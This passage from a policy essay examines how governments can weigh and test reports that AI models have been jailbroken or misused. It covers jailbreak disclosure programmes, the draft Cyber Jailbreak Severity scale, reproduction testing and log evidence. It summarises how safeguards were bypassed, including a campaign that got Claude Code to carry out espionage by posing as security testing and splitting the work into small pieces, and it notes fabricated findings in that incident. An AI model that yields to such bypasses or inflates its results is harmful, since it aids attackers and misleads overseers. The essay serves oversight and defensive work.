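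The petition contained real evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to Recall All Tesla Vehicles*, Sparks (2019) counted 109 complaints of sudden acceleration in Teslas, about 14 per 100,000 vehicle-years, compared with about one in a group of other makes. Sparks argued that driver error was unlikely to explain the difference.

NHTSA spent a year examining the claim, and its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) describes its review of vehicle data from 118 crashes. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes it reviewed, the accelerator pedal was at least 85% of the way down, and in 90% the driver never braked. The agency concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Sparks had also cited a parked car that moved with nobody in it, but the records showed that its motors were off and that it had probably slid down a snowy driveway.

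Another part of his case rested on an outside analyst's theory that a faulty switch had made a brake pedal act as an accelerator. The analyst was honest but seriously wrong, partly because Tesla had supplied bad data. Its software had reversed the acceleration figures in a crash report the analyst used, so a car speeding up seemed to be slowing down. Tesla later corrected the software.

Sparks told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that he considered the matter settled. Knowing that he had bet against Tesla would not have helped anyone find his mistake. The complaints existed, but he had drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and only the vehicle data could show that. Much of that data came from Tesla, which had far more money at stake than Sparks did, so NHTSA compared different records of the same crash where it could. Officials who rely on an AI provider's logs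 should do the same.

Drug makers have a longer record of raising safety concerns about competitors' products. In the United States, anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a safety concern. Makers of brand-name drugs often use one to question a cheaper generic version awaiting approval, and any delay keeps the competitor off the market. Carrier (2018), in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, reports that the FDA denied 92% of petitions of this type filed between 2011 and 2015, and 98% of those filed within six months of the date a patent or other exclusive right expired. Bayer filed a petition one day before its patent on a contraceptive device expired.

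One company, ViroPharma, filed 24 petitions about a single drug. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued in 2017, alleging that the petitions delayed a generic version at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had already ended, and did not decide whether the petitions were abusive.

The FDA's own figures, however, show that petitioners got at least some of what they wanted about a quarter of the time. Its *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 262 petitions resolved from 2008 to 2022. The agency denied 71%, granted 4% in full and 22% in part, and petitioners withdrew the rest. For 2011 to 2015, the report shows 69% denied outright and 25% granted in part, so Carrier's 92% denial rate probably includes many partial grants. The agency might have taken some of the requested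 steps anyway, but an official who rejected every rival's petition unread would have missed any sound points in them.

No comparable record exists for reports about AI models. An agency could start one by noting who made each report and whether it proved accurate. Officials could eventually use the record to judge reporters by their past accuracy as well as their motives.

*Company Doe v. Public Citizen*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2014, shows how hard it can be to correct a bad report fairly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission runs a public database of reports about harmful products. A company sued to keep out a report about one of its products, and a trial judge agreed that the report was misleading and barred the Commission from publishing it. The judge also let the company stay anonymous and sealed much of the case. Consumer groups appealed, and the higher court ruled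 that the secrecy violated the public's right to see court records. The company had a good reason to fight an inaccurate report, but the secrecy kept outsiders from judging whether the report was inaccurate.

### Accusations of copying

American AI companies have accused competitors of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By April the White House was making the accusation too, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

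OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit if governments restricted these competitors. But the two companies also held the account records, so only they could have noticed the pattern early. The best-informed reporter is often the one with the largest stake in the outcome.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and described copying from Gemini and Grok as well as Claude and GPT. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory listed which models each company had targeted and how the company had disguised its requests.

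That much detail makes the accusation easier to check and so more credible. How far the advisory confirms the American companies' claims depends on where the agencies got their information. Intercepted messages or third-party records would be new evidence. If the agencies mainly compiled the companies' own logs, the advisory shows that government experts found those logs convincing, which is much weaker support.

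China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that distillation is common practice everywhere, including among American companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The American advisory also accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique. Much of the dispute is therefore about scale, fake accounts and broken terms of use, and the account records bear directly on those. The ministry objected to the American companies' use of the word "attack", which adds nothing to the evidence.

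### How much a report should change an official's mind

Governments can use probability theory to combine the reporter's motives with other evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for AI models.

Suppose an official puts the chance of a serious danger at 2% before receiving any reports, and then a company reports one. The company would have a 90% chance of filing the report if the danger were real, but because it is also a competitor, it would have a 60% chance of filing one even if there were no danger.

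In 10,000 hypothetical situations like this, the danger is real in 200, and the company reports it in 180 of those. There is no serious danger in the other 9,800, but the company still files a report in 5,880. Only 180 of the 6,060 reports are right, or about 3%. A report barely raises the official's estimate from the initial 2%, because this company would probably have complained either way.

An independent team then tries to reproduce the danger. Its test succeeds with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. Among the 180 correct reports the test succeeds 171 times, and among the 5,880 unfounded ones, 294 times. A successful test therefore raises the chance of real danger to 171 out of 465, or about 37%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe model or from failing to restrict a dangerous one.

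The table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of reporter, keeping everything else the same.

| Reporter | Chance of filing an unfounded report | Chance of danger after the report | After a successful reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that complains just as often either way | 0.9 | 2% | 28% |
| The company in the example | 0.6 | 3% | 37% |
| A careful researcher with a reputation to protect | 0.1 | 16% | 78% |

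The rival's report leaves the estimate at 2% rather than lowering it, so even a thoroughly self-serving complaint is not evidence that the model is safe. The official learns far more from a good test of the rival's claim than from the careful researcher's word alone.

The result depends heavily on what the team reproduces. The 0.05 applies to a test for serious danger. A team that only confirmed the bypass would often succeed with harmless jailbreaks too. If it succeeded 80% of the time when there was no serious danger, a success would raise the 3% to only about 3.5%.

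The same arithmetic applies to Amazon and the five or more other companies that, according to Axios, contacted the government in June. Suppose there were six in all, each like the company in the example. If each had tested Fable and reached its own conclusion, their reports together would raise the chance of danger from 2% to about 19%. If the other five had contacted the government only because they heard about Amazon's finding, the figure would stay at about 3%.

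The five companies might have run Amazon's prompts themselves, which would confirm that the jailbreak worked but not that it was dangerous. They might also have shared an assumption, for example that any exploit code from a Mythos-class model was serious. Officials could have settled most of this during the calls by asking each company whether it had tested the model, when, with which prompts, and where it had first heard of the problem.

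### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Jassy could raise a jailbreak with the Treasury secretary on the day he mentioned it to the White House, but an independent researcher may struggle to get a reply from the company that makes the model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how jailbreak disclosure worked as of August 2026. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

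Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted onto the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades their findings against criteria they cannot see. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme, even after it has been repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that such agreements can stop researchers from warning governments or other developers, even when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models.

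Researchers who stay outside these programmes face legal risk. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most providers' terms of use, and companies' promises of legal protection for people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Some researchers publish their findings on social media instead, where criminals can use them before the provider fixes the problem.

After the Fable suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks that affect Fable's hacking safeguards. Reporters are not paid, but anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, since Anthropic's channel for weapons-related jailbreaks stayed closed.

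They want every developer to run a year-round reporting channel and publish its grading criteria. They also want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers notify governments. Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on companies agreeing to take part.

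Barton-Cooper and Gleave have interests of their own. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain work from a clearinghouse, and Barton-Cooper is one of the researchers who would get better treatment. But anyone can check most of their claims against the companies' published terms.

Poor reporting channels also skew which reports governments receive. Large companies can call a minister, while researchers under a non-disclosure agreement may have to stay silent, so a disproportionate share of reports will come from businesses with a commercial interest in the outcome. A clearinghouse would help by having someone neutral grade the reports before officials receive them.

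### Deterring false reports without silencing honest ones

The simplest safeguard is to ask reporters to declare their interests, including investments, contracts, competing products and any payment they expect. This is little burden on an honest reporter and helps an official judge how readily that person would file an unfounded report. A declaration would have added little in Amazon's case, since its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI were public. It would help more with a short seller or a researcher employed by a competitor.

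Governments can also require a signed statement of what the reporter saw, when, and on which version of the model. Officials would then have someone to question, but the requirement may deter an employee or a researcher who has broken a provider's terms of use. NHTSA reached a reasonable compromise in the Tesla case when Sparks's first letter lacked his name and address. The agency did not treat the letter as a valid petition, but it still included the information in its analysis. Likewise, an anonymous report about an AI model could prompt a test but not be enough to support a restriction. Officials can also keep a reporter's name from the provider.

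Telling the provider about the claim probably improves accuracy more than any other step, because the provider can spot errors quickly and holds records that nobody else has. The provider should get the prompts and outputs it needs to respond, along with an order to preserve its logs. It rarely needs the reporter's name, which it could use to close the person's account or threaten a lawsuit. Officials might reasonably delay telling the provider if they suspect it of hiding evidence, but in June 2026 Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so a delay would have done little to protect evidence.

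Penalties should apply only to people who knew their report was false, even though this leaves most misleading reports unpunished. US law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something important. Extending punishment to careless or exaggerated reports would catch more bad ones, but a researcher with only partial access to a model can't be sure how serious a finding is, and many would keep quiet if they could be fined for being wrong.

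The FDA's experience suggests that formal declarations do little by themselves. A 2007 law requires petitioners to certify that they did not delay filing, but Carrier notes that petitions increased after it took effect. The law also let the FDA quickly dismiss a petition if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face. By 2018 the agency had never used this power, according to Carrier because both conditions were hard to meet.

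In 2019 the FDA said it would refer petitions filed mainly to cause delay to the FTC, and in 2022 it made one such referral. The number of petitions it resolved fell from 28 in 2017 to 7 in 2022. The FDA thinks its new policy may have contributed to the fall, although the number had already dropped to 8 in the year before the final version took effect. The law also forbids the agency to delay a generic drug because of a petition unless it decides public health requires the delay. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the reward for a bad report, because filing one would not by itself restrict a competitor's model.

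Providers can also stop reporting problems. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the June order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A provider that expects a shutdown whenever it admits a flaw has good reason to search less hard for flaws. Governments could reduce that risk by counting a provider's own prompt report in its favour when deciding how severe a restriction to impose.

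## Testing whether the reported danger is real

A government that takes a misuse report seriously still has to find out whether the model behaves as described, whether that behaviour would help a criminal, and whether any criminal has used it. The table lists these checks in order, with rough time estimates for a report about hacking when the provider cooperates.

| Check | What it needs | Likely time |
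|---|---|---|
| Confirm the model version and settings | The reporter's account details and the provider's record of the requests | Under an hour |
| Preserve the transcripts | Complete files from the reporter and an order to the provider to keep its records | An hour or two |
| Reproduce the behaviour | The exact prompts, the same version of the model and many fresh attempts | A few hours |
| Judge whether the output works | Specialists and an isolated computer system | Hours |
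| Run the same task on other models and tools | Accounts with rival providers and agreed rules for scoring | Hours to a day |
| Test what else the bypass unlocks | A prepared set of dangerous tasks | Several days |
| Search for real misuse | The provider's logs, victims' records and outside researchers | A day for a first search, often weeks to identify a culprit |

Several of these can run at once, so a team that already had access could finish the first five in a day or two. The order to preserve records should go out first, because a provider may routinely delete old conversations.

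### Repeating what the reporter saw

Testers can't tell from a product's name which system gave the reported answer. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so a careless reporter could blame Fable for something Opus wrote. Safeguards may also differ between customers of the same model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three access tiers that give approved security professionals the company's most capable models with fewer blocks. An answer that would be alarming on a public account may be what the provider intended on an approved one. Testers also need to know what tools the model could use and what background instructions it had.

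The reporter should hand over whole conversations, including failed attempts, because one success in three attempts is very different from one in three hundred. Screenshots are a poor substitute because they leave out settings and earlier messages. After a repair, the provider should keep the old model and its old safeguards running for testers. Someone who tried Amazon's technique in July 2026, after Anthropic's repair, would almost always have failed, even though Amazon had described it accurately in June. Keeping the old safeguards running is feasible, because CAISI tested both the old and new ones.

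A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can fail several times and then work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the testing company Gray Swan publishes its results, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt aimed at chemical weapons will succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%. If a newly reported jailbreak works at that rate and each attempt is independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.943^10, or about 56%. A tester would need 51 attempts to have about a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

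A tester who fails *n* times in a row can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, provided *n* is fairly large. After 300 failures that limit is about 1%, so an attacker who can send thousands of prompts automatically might still succeed.

Failing to reproduce one jailbreak also reveals little about others. In January 2026 Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak in its latest defences, as CNAS recounts. The next month the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method that made jailbreaks easier to find. In July FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared four models under identical conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, but breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. Five days later Barton-Cooper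 and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had extracted help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's comparison still showed that some models were much cheaper to break than others, but it could not rule out an attack its testers had not tried.

### Whether the answer would help an attacker

A model can agree to a dangerous request and then answer it badly. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found that leading models usually complied with realistic requests for hacking help but were only moderately accurate. Models have improved much since then. In 2025, the AI Security Institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level hacking tasks, which usually require a person to have more than ten years' experience. Officials therefore can't assume that the output is either useless or dangerous without having someone check it.

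To test a reported hacking danger, specialists can run the model's code against an isolated copy of the target software. They should record how much of it they had to correct, because an attacker who must sort one working answer from twenty broken ones already needs most of the skill the model was supposed to supply. Checking biological or chemical instructions is slower and less certain. Nobody can safely make a weapon to test the instructions, so experts have to judge them mostly on paper, and they may disagree. It helps to have two experts grade the answers separately without knowing which model wrote them.

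When deciding whether to restrict one model, the most useful check is to give the same task to others. Testers should include the provider's older models, competitors' models, open-weight models and ordinary security software. Every model should get the same tools, number of attempts and hints. Hints matter because a skilled reporter may have divided a hard problem into steps easy enough that a weaker model might do just as well. The testers then compare how often each model succeeds, how long it takes and how much help it needs. If they recorded only whether a model ever succeeded, they would treat one that works nine times in ten as equal to one that works once in a hundred.

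This comparison can miss a real difference between models if its tasks are too easy. Weaker models matched Fable on the tasks in Amazon's report, but harder tasks might have separated them. Testers should add problems that the weaker models fail and see whether the jailbroken model can solve them. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for Fable to find flaws those models can find.

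Testers also have to decide which tools count as already available. A model is not available to most criminals if only vetted customers can use it or if misusing it would require a difficult jailbreak. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A sensible precaution is to compare the model with both today's alternatives and a fixed model from a year or two earlier. The first comparison shows what restricting this model would achieve now, and the second would reveal a gradual rise in danger across the industry.

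### How far the bypass reaches

A model that performs one forbidden task may still refuse a hundred others, so a single success is not proof of broad danger. To find out, testers apply the same bypass to a range of other tasks. A provider's own rules are a good place to start. Anthropic has published a list of what Fable's hacking classifiers should and shouldn't block, in four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, which help attackers far more than defenders.
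- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or breaking into a network, which are also part of a security tester's job. Fable blocks them until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools already detect. Fable allows many of these and blocks many others as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates.

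Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it gets only low-risk answers. One that also produces working exploits or ransomware is much more serious. Testers should try several stages of a realistic attack, because an intruder who can find a flaw still has to exploit it, move through the network and steal or destroy something.

Governments should also test how long a jailbreak keeps working. CNAS distinguishes a jailbreak that produces one answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or a long autonomous task. Before Fable's launch, the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous work within days, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model. This supports the fear some officials may have had in June that a limited jailbreak can lead to something worse. It also gives a realistic idea of how long this check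 takes.

Officials can't tell from a bypass, even a broad one, how many people would suffer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that few published risk models connect AI hacking abilities to harm. It begins to fill this gap by studying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread from computer to computer and destroy data. Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise want evaluators to consider whether criminals would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. Such estimates take much longer than a day, so governments should prepare them for the most worrying types of attack before any report arrives.

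### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the Fable dispute began, developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only hacking and has four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
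|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds experts up, and could do severe harm |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single flaw | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
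| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, it might produce excellent attack code, but only for someone who has spent weeks learning how to prompt the model.

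The grader scores capability gain first, from 0 to 4. If that score is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and grading stops. Otherwise the grader adds up all four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Graders can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the provider has no quick repair, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one.

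Anthropic's main worked example is the Log4Shell flaw. In the version set today, the jailbreak is CJS-0 because the capability gain is 0. The two versions in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021 receive higher grades. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

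A grade can become too high when other tools catch up, or too low when someone posts a secret technique online. Officials should ask when the grader assigned a grade and which tools the grader used for comparison.

### Who should do the grading

The companies whose models the CJS scale would judge helped write it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis of the first outline, warned that this would damage the scale's credibility and suggested moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, a software security group. Its writer helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, so has a stake in the suggestion, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but point out that developers usually grade jailbreaks in their own products and look better when the grades are low. They recommend letting researchers appeal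 to an independent expert.

The rule against lowering a grade does not solve this, because the provider may also choose the original scores. The grade is especially sensitive to the capability gain score, since a 0 there overrides everything else. This override also resembles Anthropic's defence in June that Amazon's jailbreak did nothing other models couldn't do. By Anthropic's own tests, that jailbreak would probably be CJS-0. The criterion is still sound, and CNAS, which had no model to defend, independently proposed a scale that is also based partly on whether a jailbreak unlocks anything new. The remedy is to have someone other than the provider run the comparison with other models.

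Adding the four scores can also give a higher total to a public, easy and broad technique that gives attackers modest help than to a secret one that gives them exceptional help with a single attack. Graders can correct for this by raising the second technique's grade, but the result then depends more on their judgement than it appears to.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where people use the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS, the software security scoring system that inspired the CJS scale, has a similar problem. A CVSS score doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected computer, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using those scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A CJS grade should likewise help officials decide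 what to investigate, but it shouldn't automatically trigger a restriction.

By November the work seemed to have moved to the Frontier Model Forum. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easily people can deploy them. These are close to three of the CJS criteria. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had worked on the CJS scale, so the new system probably developed from it.

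Meta and OpenAI's membership makes a common standard more likely, but the industry would still write it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. A regulator could adopt the industry's criteria but assign the grades itself, so no one would have to translate between rival scales.

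### Evidence that someone has misused the model

Technical tests show what a model could do for a criminal, but finding out whether a criminal has used it takes a different kind of investigation, and the evidence is usually scattered. A victim may have the attacker's code and the time of the break-in without knowing that AI was involved. An outside researcher may find a criminal service but not its customers.

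*Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reports that researchers at ThreatDown investigated Kriminal, a chatbot advertised to cybercriminals on the open web, and found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. This is good evidence of a market for the model among criminals, and the researchers obtained it without help from Grok's developer. It does not show what the customers did with the answers or whether Grok was better for the purpose than another model.

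An AI provider can link related requests because it can see which accounts made them. Its logs may show that one customer asked for help attacking a particular company, received working code and came back an hour later with a stolen password. No outside test can reveal that sequence, so the provider holds the decisive evidence about its own product, and everyone else often has to rely on its summary.

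The best-known example is Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said it had detected the campaign in September and judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran it. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing and gave it the work in small pieces. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. It acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery.

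Some security researchers complained that they couldn't check this account. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help other defenders look for the same attacker. Anthropic didn't name the victims either. It had to correct its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

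In Anthropic's defence, it said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They most needed the details and could receive them privately. Publishing the traces might also have shown the attackers how investigators had found them. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but it means the public has to rely on Anthropic's word. A government doesn't have to, because it can ask to see the evidence in confidence.

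The regulator should then examine the main claims separately. Anthropic was well placed to know that certain accounts had attempted break-ins, because it had the conversations. Its estimate of how much of the work Claude had done was less certain, because it depended on how Anthropic measured that work and on what the attackers did elsewhere. Identifying a state sponsor is harder still, because attackers can borrow another group's tools and hide their location. An intelligence agency may be able to confirm the culprit when the provider can't. But the regulator may not need to know who the culprit is if it knows that the model made a real attack easier.

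Regulators need access to logs as much as access to the model. Officials should specify the search themselves, for example by requesting every account that used the reported technique, what it targeted and which answers it received. An independent examiner can inspect a sample of the original records to check that the provider's summary is fair, and can also compare the provider's records with a victim's. If Claude wrote an unusual piece of code at 2:10 and the same code appeared on the victim's network at 2:25, the match is much stronger evidence than either record alone.

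Sometimes the logs won't exist, because some business customers insist that providers keep none of their conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines this arrangement, known as zero data retention, with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring may stop an attack as it happens, but investigators who arrive a week later may have only an alert to examine. When customers use a model through another company's cloud service, that company may also hold some of the records. A search that finds nothing can't prove that nobody misused the model, especially if attackers spread ordinary-looking requests over many accounts. But it weakens a claim of widespread abuse if the provider kept good records and an outsider checked the search.

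### Who can test independently

An independent tester needs the public version of the model to reproduce a jailbreak. A version without safeguards is also useful because it shows the most that any jailbreak could release. If that version can't perform the dangerous task, officials can worry much less about the jailbreak. If it can, they still have to find out whether the reported jailbreak unlocks that ability in the public version. In the Fable case, testers could have used Mythos 5 as the version without safeguards.

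In the United States, CAISI is the obvious tester, with help from the NSA. It finished testing Fable's safeguards within three weeks of the order, but it is less clear how quickly it could reproduce a new jailbreak without any preparation. The early access Anthropic has since promised should save time if CAISI has to examine an Anthropic model again.

CAISI's findings on Fable reached the public mainly through Anthropic, and at least one later account overstated them. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had reported that CAISI thought well of the safeguards, but had not attributed the 99% figure to CAISI. CAISI could prevent such errors by publishing a short statement of what it tested and found, without the prompts.

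The AI Security Institute has the best public record for speed, as its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows. But it is part of the British government, and the American order in June, as written, would have shut out most of its staff as foreign nationals. A government that wants a second opinion from an ally should exempt the ally's testers from such an order.

Private evaluators can compare models' safeguards before a dispute begins. Gray Swan tests new models as they come out and had published reports on 78 of them by late 2026. An official could look up in a few minutes how a model's safeguards compared with its rivals', but these standard tests can't show whether a newly reported technique works. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which also makes its results harder for outsiders to check. FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would have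 to spend are easier to apply to a real threat, but some of the developers it ranks are also its clients.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for receiving reports, reproducing each jailbreak and its variants, and testing them on models from across the industry. The two agencies would also meet providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Much of the benefit would come from preparation, because agencies that already had accounts, test tasks and experts with security clearance could spend the first day of an emergency testing the model instead of arranging access to it.

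## What emergency powers require before a hearing

Officials who want to restrict a model before its provider has had a hearing need a law that allows it, and in the United States that law must satisfy the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Due process ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the loss, but for more than a century the Supreme Court has let officials act first in urgent cases and hold the hearing afterwards.

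The main cases involved poultry, disability benefits, a racehorse trainer, coal mines and a bank president. To rely on them, an AI provider would first have to show that it had lost property in the constitutional sense. The Court counted the trainer's licence and the bank president's job as property. AI companies generally need no licence to offer a model, so a provider's best argument is probably that its existing contracts with customers are property.

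### Acting first and proving it later

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse so that they could destroy it, based on their own finding that the meat had gone bad. The company refused, and the inspectors stopped its whole business, which held about $2 million worth of goods on an average day. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the city's power to seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing.

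The company had argued that there was no emergency, because frozen poultry would keep for three months, long enough for the city to hold a hearing. The justices replied that someone would have to guard the barrels in the meantime, which would cost money and might not work. They largely let legislatures decide when a danger to public health justifies skipping the hearing. On this view, an official may not have to prove that harm is hours away if the legislature has decided that this kind of danger calls for immediate action.

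The owner's protection was the right to sue for damages afterward. The inspectors' finding would not bind the court, and to defend themselves they had to persuade a jury that the food had been unfit. The justices set no deadline for this hearing, since the owner chose when to sue. Putting the burden of proof on the inspectors also partly answered the company's complaint that destroying the food would destroy evidence it needed. Officials who suspend a hosted AI model avoid that problem if the provider keeps a copy for testing. But the threat of a lawsuit restrains officials less than it did in 1908, because they now have broad immunity from personal damages claims.

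The justices were much less sympathetic to the closure of the warehouse. They said stopping the entire business to obtain 47 barrels seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976) set out the test American courts use to decide how much procedure someone is owed. Courts weigh the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how far added safeguards would reduce that risk.

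George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency read his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency told him its tentative conclusion and let him reply in writing before the payments stopped. He could have an oral hearing afterwards, but a final decision would come more than a year after the cut-off. The Court accepted this delay by six votes to two, according to FindLaw. It reasoned that doctors can explain their findings well on paper, that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and that a claimant who won would receive all the missed payments.

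The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Claimants won 58.6% of appeals at a late stage of the process, but only 3.3% of all decisions were reversed. Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. An agency that restricted AI models would have similar trouble measuring its accuracy. A low rate of successful appeals could mean that its decisions were sound, or that providers found it quicker to negotiate than to sue.

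Eldridge's case was not an emergency, and he had a chance to reply before he lost anything. Under the same test, a government would still need a good reason to deny an AI provider a few hours to answer a misuse report in writing. A reply takes little effort and could expose a serious mistake, such as the reporter having tested the wrong model. The best reason would be evidence that attackers were likely to exploit the delay. A provider also has more to lose than Eldridge in one respect, because it would not automatically be repaid for lost sales if the restriction proved wrong.

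### How soon the hearing must follow

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) that a state could suspend a horse trainer's licence before a hearing if it had probable cause. A urine test had found a drug in John Barchi's horse after a harness race in New York in June 1976. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but a racing official suspended his licence for 15 days. The Court held that the word of the official who tested the horse was enough to show that someone had drugged it, even though nobody had yet challenged the test.

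The state had no direct evidence that Barchi was to blame. Its rules made trainers responsible for guarding their horses, so it presumed that he had either given the drug or been careless, and the Court accepted this as a starting point. A government could similarly presume that a jailbroken model is dangerous, but that presumption would be much weaker because testers can jailbreak almost any model, whereas a drugged racehorse is good evidence that something has gone wrong in the stable.

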